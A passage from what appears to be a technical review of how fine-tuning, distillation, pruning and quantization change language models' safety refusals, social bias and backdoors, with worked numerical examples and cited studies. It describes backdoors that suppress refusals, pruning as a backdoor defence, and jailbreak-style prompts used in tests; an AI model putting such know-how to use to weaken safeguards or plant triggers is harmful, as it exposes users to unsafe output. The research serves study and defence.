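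Many researchers think safety training is fragile because it makes only a small, low-rank change to the parent's pretrained weights, which later training or perhaps even rounding can easily disturb. Budathoki and colleagues provide some evidence for this by measuring the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, before and after distillation. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.53 with the chat template and 0.99 with the plain template. Qwen's figures were almost the same, and Llama's were 0.75 and 0.97.

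It is less clear whether a model still recognises harm after it stops refusing. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings suppressed refusal, but the models could still detect harmful requests. In Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma student, chat-format distillation halved the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction, so that model may also have become worse at detecting harm. Seth and colleagues cite work in which the weight changes behind safety could not be linearly separated from those behind other abilities. If this is generally true, restoring only a small part of the weights may not repair all the damage.

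Pathmanathan and Huang's account fits student models that have learned safe reasoning but use it inconsistently. It also implies that choosing a safer teacher will not be enough if the base model tends to behave unsafely, because the student inherits behaviour from both.

### Repairs and what they cost

A developer with a finished model can try to add the lost safety training back. Seth and colleagues subtract the weights of an instruction-tuned model from those of a copy with extra safety training, then add the difference to the fine-tuned model:

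W_repaired = W_fine-tuned + α (W_safer copy − W_original)

where α sets the size of the correction. This takes seconds but requires both reference models. In the small Llama whose refusal rate had fallen to 13.6 percent after training on code, it raised the rate to 68 percent. Repeating the fine-tuning with a safeguard that limits conflict with safety gave 89 percent, and training the finished model directly against harmful answers gave 99 percent.

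The last two figures exceed the original model's 78 percent, but this is not necessarily an improvement, because the average covers only harmful requests and would not show whether a model had started to refuse harmless ones. Repair can also have other severe side effects, as when SCRUB, one of the methods in the same study, reduced a model's accuracy on school maths problems to zero.

Several other remedies give up some ability in exchange for safety:

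- **Protecting refusals during training.** After deliberately harmful fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.5 percent on maths with *RefusalGuard* and 72.5 percent with ordinary LoRA.
- **Distilling in the plain format.** Gemma's score for following instructions rose only from 22.4 to 23.6, compared with 30.2 in the chat format.
- **Choosing among several answers.** Pathmanathan and Huang generate eight answers and keep the one whose internal activations least resemble the base model's. This reduced unsafe answers by 28 to 35 percent on average, but scores fell by 7.6 percent in maths and 11.4 percent in general knowledge. It also requires eight times as much text generation.

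Pan and colleagues avoided a loss of accuracy by auditing the student before repairing it. They compared its explanations with the original model's, had the teacher rewrite those that had become more harmful, and continued training the student on the rewrites and the old data. This removed 72.6 percent of the harmful cases, and accuracy stayed at about 68 to 69 percent. The audit required the correct answer to each question, which a developer may not have for open-ended tasks.

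Lee and colleagues train the student on its own responses instead of using an external teacher. For harmful prompts, they tell the student that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then collect its reasoning and reply. They discard anything a safety filter rejects and train the student on the rest without the added instruction. For harmless prompts, they use its ordinary answers. The method depends on the student still being able to reason about harm, even if it usually complies with harmful requests.

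Their argument for self-written data concerns how far the training target lies from the student's existing behaviour. Let p be the student's distribution over answers to a prompt, α the share of those answers that pass the filter, and p⁺ the distribution of the ones that pass. For any set of safe target answers with distribution r,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term comes from dropping the unsafe answers and cannot be avoided. The second term is zero only if the targets have the same distribution as the student's own safe answers.

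Suppose a student gives an unsafe answer 50 percent of the time, a short refusal 40 percent of the time and a long refusal 10 percent of the time. Removing the unsafe answers leaves 80 percent short refusals and 20 percent long ones, at a distance of 0.69 from the student's original behaviour. A teacher that gives 20 percent short refusals and 80 percent long ones is just as safe, but its answers are at a distance of 1.52. The instruction to refuse can also change the mix of answers, so Lee and colleagues' method reaches the minimum distance exactly only for harmless prompts.

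In Qwen3-1.7B, harmful answers on StrongReject fell from 36 to 10 percent, while average reasoning accuracy fell only from 64.9 to 64.4 percent. The model refused 2.0 percent of harmless prompts, up from 1.2 percent. Training on refusals without reasoning lowered harmful answers further, to 6 percent, but that model refused 62 percent of harmless prompts.

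## What does pruning remove, and for whom?

Fine-tuning and distillation can weaken refusals because training changes the weights. Pruning needs little or no training, so what a pruned model loses depends mainly on the developer's rule for choosing which weights to remove.

### How to choose what to remove

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. It ignores the inputs those weights multiply, which is a drawback in large language models, where a few internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore score each weight w by

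S = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the size of the weight's input, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared values over sample texts called the calibration data. The method, Wanda, removes the lowest-scoring weights leading into each neuron and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose a neuron in the conservation group's animal sorter has three inputs, and the group wants to remove one. The group runs 100 calibration pictures through the network, and one of the pictures shows a rare white badger.

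| What the input responds to | Weight | Input values | ‖x‖ | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur texture | 0.5 | 2 in every picture | 20 | 10 |
| Body outline | 1.0 | 0.5 in every picture | 5 | 5 |
| White coat | 0.8 | 5 in one picture, 0 in the rest | 5 | 4 |

Magnitude pruning removes the fur-texture weight, which changes the neuron's output by 1 in all 100 pictures. Wanda removes the white-coat weight, which changes the output by 4 for the white badger and has no effect on the other 99 pictures. The total squared change is smaller for Wanda, at 16 compared with 100 for magnitude pruning, but all of it comes from the one unusual animal.

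Wanda preserves average performance well. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60 to 54 percent with Wanda and to 47 percent with magnitude pruning. The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights, lost only 0.3 points with Wanda. SparseGPT, a slower method that also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, gave similar results.

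Setting individual weights to zero does not necessarily make a model smaller or faster. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, found that Mistral-7B took up 14.5 gigabytes and ran at the same speed before and after this kind of pruning, because the file still stores the zeros and ordinary hardware still multiplies by them. Structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, does save space and time, but it usually reduces accuracy more than zeroing the same share of individual weights.

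### Why common cases come first

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a limit on how much pruning can harm one group of examples. If pruning moves the weights a distance d from the parent's, the group's average loss rises by at most about

‖g‖ × d + ½ × λ × d²

where g is the gradient of the group's loss at the parent's weights and λ measures how sharply that loss curves. The distance d is the same for every group, so any difference between groups comes from g and λ.

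Small groups tend to have larger gradients. Training ends when the average gradient over all examples is close to zero, which only requires the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, to nearly cancel out. If 90 percent of the training pictures were taken by day and 10 percent at night, exact cancellation means 0.9 × g_day + 0.1 × g_night = 0, so the night gradient is nine times as long as the day gradient. The other term, λ, can be large for groups whose examples lie close to the boundary between two answers.

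A large gradient allows heavy damage but does not guarantee it, because the formula gives only an upper limit. Tran and colleagues' experiments with pruning a network that classified faces by ethnicity suggest that such damage does occur. White people made up 42 percent of the data, and accuracy for them stayed steady or rose under heavy pruning. Accuracy for the smallest category, "Others", with 7 percent of the data, started lower and fell sharply.

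### Which examples suffer

Hooker, Courville and colleagues began research on this uneven damage with *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained 30 image networks without pruning and 30 more at each of several pruning levels, removing the smallest weights as training went on. They flagged a test picture if the most common answer from the 30 unpruned networks differed from the most common answer from the 30 networks at a given pruning level. Flagging pictures this way does not require their correct labels.

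| Weights removed | Accuracy on ImageNet | Classes affected unevenly | Flagged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 of 1,000 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 of 1,000 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 of 1,000 | 5,136 |

A class counts as unevenly affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. Among these classes, the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

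Some of the flags probably have nothing to do with pruning. The researchers also converted networks to a 16-bit number format, which barely changed accuracy, but the comparison still flagged 2,019 pictures and 58 classes. Chance alone would produce about 50 flagged classes at the 5 percent significance level they used. Random differences between separately trained networks may therefore account for roughly 2,000 of the flagged pictures at each pruning level, which would leave about 3,000 attributable to pruning at the 90 percent level.

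The flagged pictures were also hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 40 percent of a sample of them correctly. Some had no single right answer. When Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 flagged and unflagged pictures, the participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 percent of the flagged pictures and 9 percent of the others. Flagged pictures were also more likely to show several objects (59 versus 40 percent) or to require a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab (44 versus 9 percent).

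In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Removing 95 percent of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent, but errors rose unevenly. The table's error rates after pruning are calculated from the relative increases reported in the study.

| Error | Before | After | Relative increase |
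|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling men blond who are not | 0.9% | 1.4% | 50% |
| Labelling women blond who are not | 4.1% | 4.4% | 6% |
| Missing blond men | 63% | 68% | 8% |
| Missing blond women | 19% | 27% | 40% |
| Any error on young men | 2.3% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Any error on older men | 2.5% | 3.7% | 49% |

Hooker and colleagues link the 50 percent increase for men to the rarity of blond men in the training data, where they appear in 0.85 percent of pictures, compared with 14 percent for blond women. But total errors rose about 25 percent for both men and women, because the pruned networks missed many more blond women. The difference by age is clearer, with errors up 36 percent for older people and 21 percent for younger ones.

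The study also ranks pictures by how much the pruned and unpruned networks' answers differ. If 20 of 30 unpruned networks answer "blond" but only 16 of 30 pruned ones do, "blond" is the most common answer in both sets, but the picture scores 8 because the counts differ by four for "blond" and by four for "not blond". An auditor can inspect the highest-scoring pictures without knowing anyone's age or gender.

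### Stereotypes in pruned language models

Rath and Maliakkal pruned three language models and gave them 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. Each question asks which of two people fits a description, but the text does not contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". The stereotype score is the share of answers in which the model chooses the stereotyped person, and random guessing among the three options would give about 0.33. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

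| Model, pruned with Wanda | Rise in perplexity, half removed | Score, unpruned | Score, half removed | Score, 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.5% | 0.282 | 0.519 | 0.405 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.5% | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.332 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.6% | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.381 |

When half of Mistral's weights were removed, its stereotype score rose by 83.7 percent but its perplexity barely changed, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the increase. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that pruning methods that better preserve general performance pose more risk of bias. With half the weights removed, only the Mistral result supports this conclusion. In Phi, Wanda left the stereotype score almost unchanged, whereas magnitude pruning raised it to about a third.

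Much of the increase at 70 percent may be guesswork. At that level, Gemma chose the stereotyped person 33 percent of the time and "unknown" 34 percent of the time, about what random picking among three answers would produce. The study reports that Gemma gave a stereotyped answer to 59 percent of the questions on which it had previously given none. But a question counted if just one of five attempts produced a stereotyped answer, and five independent random guesses would include at least one 87 percent of the time.

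The direction of the change can also depend on the test. In *Debias-SparseGPT*, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with Wanda and measured how often the model correctly declined to choose between two people. This rate rose from 30 to 42 percent on the UnQover test but fell from 76 to 68 percent on BBQ. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate instead fell from 73 to 62 percent on UnQover and rose slightly on BBQ.

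Their own method adds pairs of sentences to the calibration data, such as the same remark about women and about men. If X₀ and X₁ are a layer's inputs for the two sentences, W its original weights and V its pruned weights, the method minimises

½‖WX₀ − VX₀‖² + ½‖WX₁ − VX₁‖² + ‖W(X₀ − X₁) − V(X₀ − X₁)‖²

The first two terms preserve the layer's output for each sentence, and the third preserves the difference between the two outputs. Llama pruned this way declined to choose 60 percent of the time on UnQover, twice the parent's 30 percent, and 71 percent of the time on BBQ. The formula does not explain the increase on UnQover, since it only penalises departures from the parent.

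Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *Less Is More?*, pruned three language models with several methods and checked whether the models' summaries of political tweets and product reviews fairly reflected the range of opinions. They also varied whether the calibration texts were one-sided, balanced or mixed. The choice of pruning method affected fairness more than the choice of calibration texts, and fairness generally declined as they removed more weights.

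The pruning method HGLA removes weights that respond weakly to the input but strongly affect the output. In 100 pairwise comparisons of five pruning methods, human judges rated the summaries from the model pruned with HGLA the fairest. HGLA led Wanda by 46 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 57 percent. The judges saw summaries from only one small model at one pruning level, and the ranking did not include the unpruned model.

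### Speech recognition

In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) studied a system that passes the output of Whisper, a speech encoder, to a language model. They removed Whisper's top layers two at a time and, after each cut, retrained the small component that connects the two models. The table gives the word error rate, which is the number of transcription errors divided by the number of words spoken.

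| Speakers | All 32 layers | 2 removed | 8 removed | Growth after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% | 1.87-fold |
| White | 20.6% | 20.1% | 31.7% | 1.54-fold |
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% | 1.93-fold |
| Native Hawaiian | 13.4% | 13.7% | 31.4% | 2.34-fold |
| Everyone | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% | 1.74-fold |

After the first cut, the overall error rate fell, but the rate for Black speakers rose by 0.9 points. This small rise is weak evidence of harm, because the researchers compared seven ethnic groups and trained each version only once. Removing eight layers did far more damage. Error rates rose most in percentage points for Black speakers, but they rose proportionally more for Asian and Native Hawaiian speakers, who had started with the lowest rates. The gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, while the ratio of their error rates fell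 slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92.

The pattern was milder on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. Error rates for speakers with Indian and South Asian accents were 1.42 times those for US speakers before pruning and 1.39 times after eight layers were removed. LoRA training after pruning lowered error rates for every ethnic group in the first dataset, but it helped the best-served groups more. With ten layers removed, it lowered them by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 points for Black speakers.

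### Inherited, created or uncovered?

The gap between groups in a pruned model is the parent's gap plus whatever pruning adds. Before pruning, the speech system's error rate was 6.6 points higher for Black speakers than for White speakers. Removing eight layers widened the gap to 19.3 points, so about a third of it was inherited. In the blond-hair networks, by contrast, the worst failure was mostly inherited, since the unpruned networks already missed 63 percent of blond men.

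The part that pruning adds can have two sources. Damage can create new errors, as when Gemma lost the ability to recognise an unanswerable question and apparently started guessing. Pruning can also uncover a bias that other weights in the parent had cancelled out. Suppose some neurons add 3 to the score of a stereotyped answer and others subtract 3. The parent shows no bias, but if pruning removes only the neurons that subtract, the stereotyped answer's score rises by 3.

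Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) provide evidence in *Fairness Pruning* that such opposing neurons exist. They gave small language models pairs of prompts that differed in one attribute, such as "man" or "woman", and found the neurons whose activity changed most. Switching off at most 40 of these in Llama-3.2-1B preserved 99.5 percent of its general abilities on average, but measured bias sometimes rose and sometimes fell. They attribute this to their score, which measures the size of a neuron's response but not its direction, so each selected set mixed neurons that push towards the stereotype with neurons that push against it.

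Uncovering is also the more likely explanation for Mistral. Its score of 0.519 is well above the 0.33 expected from guessing, and the score rose in all five categories tested, including age and religion. Wanda does not alter the surviving weights and uses no information about stereotypes, so the preference for stereotyped answers probably came from associations already in the parent. Rath and Maliakkal suggest, but did not test, that Wanda removed weights that help the model withhold judgement because those weights contribute little when the model processes general web text.

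### Does pruning remove backdoors?

The same bias toward common cases could help against a backdoor. If one input to a neuron is active only when a picture contains a yellow square, that input is zero on clean calibration pictures. Wanda would therefore score its weight zero and remove it first, however large the weight is. Magnitude pruning would keep a large weight, which may be why removing the smallest 80 percent of weights did little against the image backdoor described earlier.

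Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested whether backdoors rely on neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. They ran clean data through three backdoored networks and removed the least active neurons until accuracy had fallen by about 4 percentage points. They also tried fine-tuning on clean data, alone and after pruning. The table gives attack success rates.

| Task | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
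|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recognising spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Recognising road signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-tuning alone often failed because clean data left the backdoor's weights almost unchanged, as in the earlier yellow-square example. But Liu and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can share neurons with normal behaviour. In that case, pruning alone failed because it damaged normal accuracy before it removed the backdoor. Fine-tuning worked better because clean data activated the shared neurons.

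Later results for language models are weaker. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tried six ways of removing attention heads from BERT, then fine-tuned the model. For a backdoor triggered by sentence structure, the best method reduced the share of negative texts that the model labelled positive from 42 to 32 percent. For one triggered by writing style, the share fell from 35 to 28 percent. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning reduced the shares to 33 and 28 percent, so removing heads added little.

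In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of pruning depends on what the backdoor does. They pruned language models with backdoors that either suppressed refusals or made answers strongly negative in tone, and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Removing half the attention heads lowered the success rate of the refusal-suppressing backdoor from about 21 to 10 percent, and removing half the MLP layers, which process each token separately, lowered it to 7 percent. The models kept about 75 percent of their original MMLU score. Some of the drop in attack success may reflect lost competence, since an attack counts as successful only if the model produces the harmful content.

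The sentiment backdoor weakened only as fast as general ability. Its success rate fell from 46 to about 26 percent, while the MMLU score fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. With 90 percent removed, the success rate rose to between 61 and 81 percent, although the models scored no better than chance on MMLU. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as the backdoor persisting and sometimes growing stronger. However, another language model judged the tone of the answers, and it may have counted some garbled text as negative. Running the same pruned models without the trigger would show how much of the increase comes from the backdoor.

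## What does quantization change in a model's behaviour?

Quantization slightly changes nearly all of a network's weights, whereas pruning removes some of them. The quantized model's average behaviour usually stays close to the parent's, but many individual answers change.

### The rounding rule

The simplest method rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step D:

Q(w) = D × round(w/D), with D = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

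Here N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group that shares the step. Suppose the largest weight in a group has size 0.8. With 4 bits, the step is 0.8/8 = 0.1, and the sixteen available values run from −0.8 to 0.7. A weight of 0.52 is rounded to 0.5. Removing one bit doubles the step.

| Bits | Step | 0.52 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00625 | 0.51875 | 0.00125 |
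| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

A single large weight makes the rounding step coarser for its whole group, so developers usually keep the groups small. The default 4-bit format that Kaya (2026) tested in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* uses groups of 64, and storing each group's settings raises the true size to 4.5 bits per weight. The gap between the labelled and true size can be larger. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) found that a "2-bit" copy of a Qwen model took up 2.8 bits per weight because its makers had kept the sensitive parts at higher precision.

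Rounding can also erase small changes made in training. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, the 4-bit copy stores 0.5 either way. This is one reason quantization can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

### Choosing where the error falls

Plain rounding does not depend on a weight's inputs. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, run calibration texts through the model first, as Wanda does for pruning.

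*GPTQ* (2022) introduced a quantization method of the same name. The method rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and, as *GPTVQ* (2024) describes, adjusts the weights not yet rounded to make up for the error in the layer's output. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.54 and 0.33, and their inputs were always equal in the calibration texts. When both inputs are 1, the original output is 0.87. Plain rounding to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, an error of 0.07. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.5 and adds the lost 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.37 and rounds to 0.4. The output is then 0.9, an error of 0.03.

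GPTQ reduces the error on common texts because the two inputs are equal there, but it can increase the error on rare texts where they differ. If an unusual text activates only the second input, GPTQ's output is 0.4 instead of 0.33, an error of 0.07, whereas plain rounding would have been off by only 0.03.

AWQ protects the weights that matter most to the output. *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025) explains that protecting only 1 percent of the weights can greatly reduce the damage from quantization, and that these weights should be chosen by the size of the activations, not of the weights. AWQ multiplies the chosen weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. For example, when rounding to the nearest 0.1 with a factor of 2, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.68 and rounds to 0.7, which acts like 0.35 because its input is halved. Plain rounding would have turned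 the weight into 0.3.

The choice of calibration text can affect the result of quantization. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026), switching texts changed GPTQ's input statistics by 15 to 28 percent in the layers shown, though this does not necessarily change how the weights are rounded. *AWQ* (2023) reports that its method does not overfit the calibration set.

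Ferrara argues that calibrating a quantizer on code and chat does not lead it to preserve the weights that keep a model from producing stereotypes unprompted. Ferrara assumes that these weights matter little for the calibration text, which was inferred from the quantized models' biased answers and not measured directly.

### Why equal accuracy hides changed answers

Suppose the conservation group tests its animal sorter on 1,000 pictures before and after quantization. Rounding turns 40 right answers into wrong ones and 38 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, even though 78 answers have switched between right and wrong.

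In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with copies made by six quantization methods on seven sets of questions. The copies' accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the originals', but up to 13.6 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the researchers called flips. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the count by 20 to 40 percent on multiple-choice questions.

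Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, wrote the relation as a formula:

new score = old score + V × (2f − 1)/N

V is the number of flips, f is the share of flips that are improvements, and N is now the number of questions. In the animal example, V is 78 and f is 38/78, so the score changes by −2/1,000. When exactly half the flips are improvements, the score stays the same however many flips there are.

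Developers often use the KL divergence between the token probabilities of the original model and its quantized copy as an easy-to-compute measure of the copy's quality. Nikolić and colleagues tested this on 28 quantized copies of one model and 41 of another. Across all the copies, higher divergence was associated with lower scores, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the copies closest to the original, which developers are most likely to choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant. Among these copies, the divergence still tracked the number of flips, but it was a poor indicator of whether they were improvements.

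Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, looked for a measure that converts directly into changed decisions. The study covers 802 copies of 19 models, which Felicio had quantized, pruned or disturbed with random noise. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio compared their predictions for the next token at every position. The flip rate here is the share of positions at which the most probable token changes, whether or not either token is correct. Total variation at one position is

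TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to token i. The study averages this over all positions.

If the original model gives fox a probability of 0.48, badger 0.42 and deer 0.10, and the quantized copy gives them 0.43, 0.46 and 0.11, the top answer changes from fox to badger. The total variation is half of 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.05, and the KL divergence is about 0.005. Doubling all three changes would double the total variation to 0.10 but roughly quadruple the KL divergence, to 0.02.

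Across the 802 copies, the median ratio of the flip rate to total variation was 1.05, and 95 percent of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore means about 5 percent of the tokens would change. The number of flips for a given KL divergence varied much more with the model and the text. When Felicio compared pairs of copies from different models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11 percent of pairs and the lower total variation in 1 percent.

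The near-equality has been observed but is not mathematically guaranteed. In a later test on program code, the median ratio for one new model was 0.91. The flip rate measures how faithful a copy is to its parent, not how much the change harms its performance. Two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had nearly the same flip rate, but their changes in accuracy on maths problems differed by 38 points.

### Why near-ties flip first

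Rounding shifts every logit a little. The most probable answer changes only if these shifts close the gap between the top two logits, called the margin. Ferrara treats the change in the margin as random, with a typical size σ that doubles with each bit removed. The chance that an answer with margin m flips is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For illustration, let σ be 0.5 at 4 bits.

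| Bits | σ | Chance of a flip, margin 0.25 | Chance of a flip, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 31% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 1 | 40% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 45% | 16% |

Quantizing a model to 4 bits often changes its answer when its top options were nearly tied, but almost never when it was confident. Confident answers start to change at 3 bits or fewer, so a behaviour that seems unaffected at one precision can deteriorate quickly at the next one down.

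Margins also help explain why gains and losses nearly cancel. A model tends to be less certain when it is wrong, so its incorrect answers change more easily. Dutta and colleagues found that one 4-bit copy of Llama-2-70B changed 5.0 percent of the originally correct answers and 13.2 percent of the incorrect ones. If the original model had 600 correct and 400 incorrect answers, the copy would lose 30 correct answers and change 53 incorrect ones. If those 53 moved at random to one of the other three options, about 18 would become correct. The real number is usually higher because the other options are not equally likely.

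A long reply can have many points where two tokens are almost equally likely. If quantization changes which one the model picks, the rest of the reply continues from different text. Kaya compared three chat models with 8-bit copies, whose average predictions were almost identical to the originals'. Only 7 to 35 percent of the replies matched word for word. The judgement of whether a reply was harmful changed for 3 to 10 percent of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. A single changed reply is therefore weak evidence that quantization has made a model more or less safe.

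### Stable totals, changed answers about people

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found the same pattern for social bias. The study tested five quantized copies of each of ten models on thirteen sets of questions. Even where the total bias score had not changed significantly, 13 to 14 percent of answers flipped between biased and unbiased on two multiple-choice tests, and 21 percent did on a test of longer conversations, which a language model judged. On two other open-ended tests, the same judge often labelled harmless answers as biased, so the flip rates for those tests are upper limits.

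Quantization was 3 to 11 times as likely to change answers the original model was uncertain about as answers it was confident in. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers flipped, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause. The total bias score changed significantly in about 2 percent of comparisons at 8 bits and 9 to 13 percent at 4 bits. At 4 bits, significant changes were only slightly less common with GPTQ (9 percent) and AWQ (11 percent) than with plain rounding (12 percent).

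A stable total can also hide opposite changes for different groups. Across the quantized copies of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 percent, while those about men rose by 7 percent. The largest changes in any single copy were a 14.1 percent fall for short people and an 18.6 percent rise for men, in two different models. Hua and colleagues compared many combinations of model, method and group, so chance probably accounts for part of these extremes.

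At 3 bits, the totals change as well. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) reused the 12,148 unanswerable BBQ questions from their pruning study and again asked each one five times. They counted how many of the questions on which the full-precision model had never chosen the stereotyped person received at least one stereotyped answer after quantization.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
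|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83.3% |

The steep rise between 4 and 3 bits fits the margin model, in which confident answers start to change. Perplexity predicted this rise poorly. Mistral's perplexity increased the least, but the model developed new stereotyped answers on more than twice as many questions as Qwen did.

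The new answers were mostly consistent. At 3 bits, Phi gave stereotyped answers in 19.5 percent of all attempts at the previously unbiased questions. Since only 21.1 percent of these questions had changed at all, Phi must have given the stereotyped answer to the changed ones about nine times in ten, which is too often to be explained by occasional random slips.

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that a heavily quantized model loses its ability to withhold judgement and falls back on stereotypes from pretraining. Their averages support the first claim better than the second. From full precision to 3 bits, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4 to 63.1 percent, while the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 to 24.2 percent. The remaining answers, which named the other person, must have risen from about 6.1 to 12.7 percent. The lost "unknown" answers were therefore split almost equally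 between the two people. This looks more like a failure to recognise unanswerable questions than stronger prejudice, although stereotyped answers still became much more common.

A fall in stereotyped answers can be equally misleading. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) included BBQ questions whose text contains the answer. Of 50 quantized copies, 26 gave fewer biased answers than their originals, but 20 of those also answered "unknown" more often when they should have given the answer. In one small model, biased answers fell by 15 percentage points and unnecessary "unknown" answers rose by 16, while accuracy barely changed. The change in biased answers also depended on the prompt's wording, and its direction was the same under all five wordings in only 14 of the 50 copies.

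### Do refusals survive?

Quantization can also change which requests a model refuses while the total number of refusals stays nearly constant. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounded the intermediate results that a language model stores and reuses as it writes, rather than the model's weights. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful requests fell only from 35.6 to 33.4 percent. But it complied with 20.2 percent of the requests it had previously refused, or about 23, and refused about 16 that it had not refused before.

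Studies of quantized weights disagree about whether the total stays constant. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with up to about 7 billion weights each. In 7 of 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of text quality stayed steady or improved. A developer who checked safety only if quality had dropped would have approved all seven.

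Ferrara found no such loss in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model with 27 billion weights. It refused about 98 percent of harmful requests at every precision from full down to 1.1 bits per weight. The 1.1-bit version was a separately built low-precision model, so the clearest comparison goes down only to 2.8 bits. But roughly a quarter of the quantized model's answers to open-ended questions contained an unprompted stereotype.

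Much of the disagreement about refusals is due to differences in the quantizer. Kadadekar also tested copies of the same small models in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format of the llama.cpp software that stores some parts of the model at higher precision. The refusal rates of these copies, as scored by a language model, changed by less than 3 percentage points. Ferrara's copies used formats from the same family.

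Some of the difference may come from software rather than rounding. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp copies in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in others, and a change in how a program formats the prompt can be enough to affect refusals. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B also scored about 8 points higher than the original on text quality, which would be odd if rounding were the only change.

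Kaya's experiments are stronger evidence that the details of the rounding matter. Kaya ran two kinds of test on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The first supplied the opening words of a compliant reply and checked whether the model continued it. The second used prompts designed to get around the model's safety training and left the model to write the whole reply.

| Change from full precision to 4 bits | Continued a harmful reply | Complied with a disguised request |
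|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
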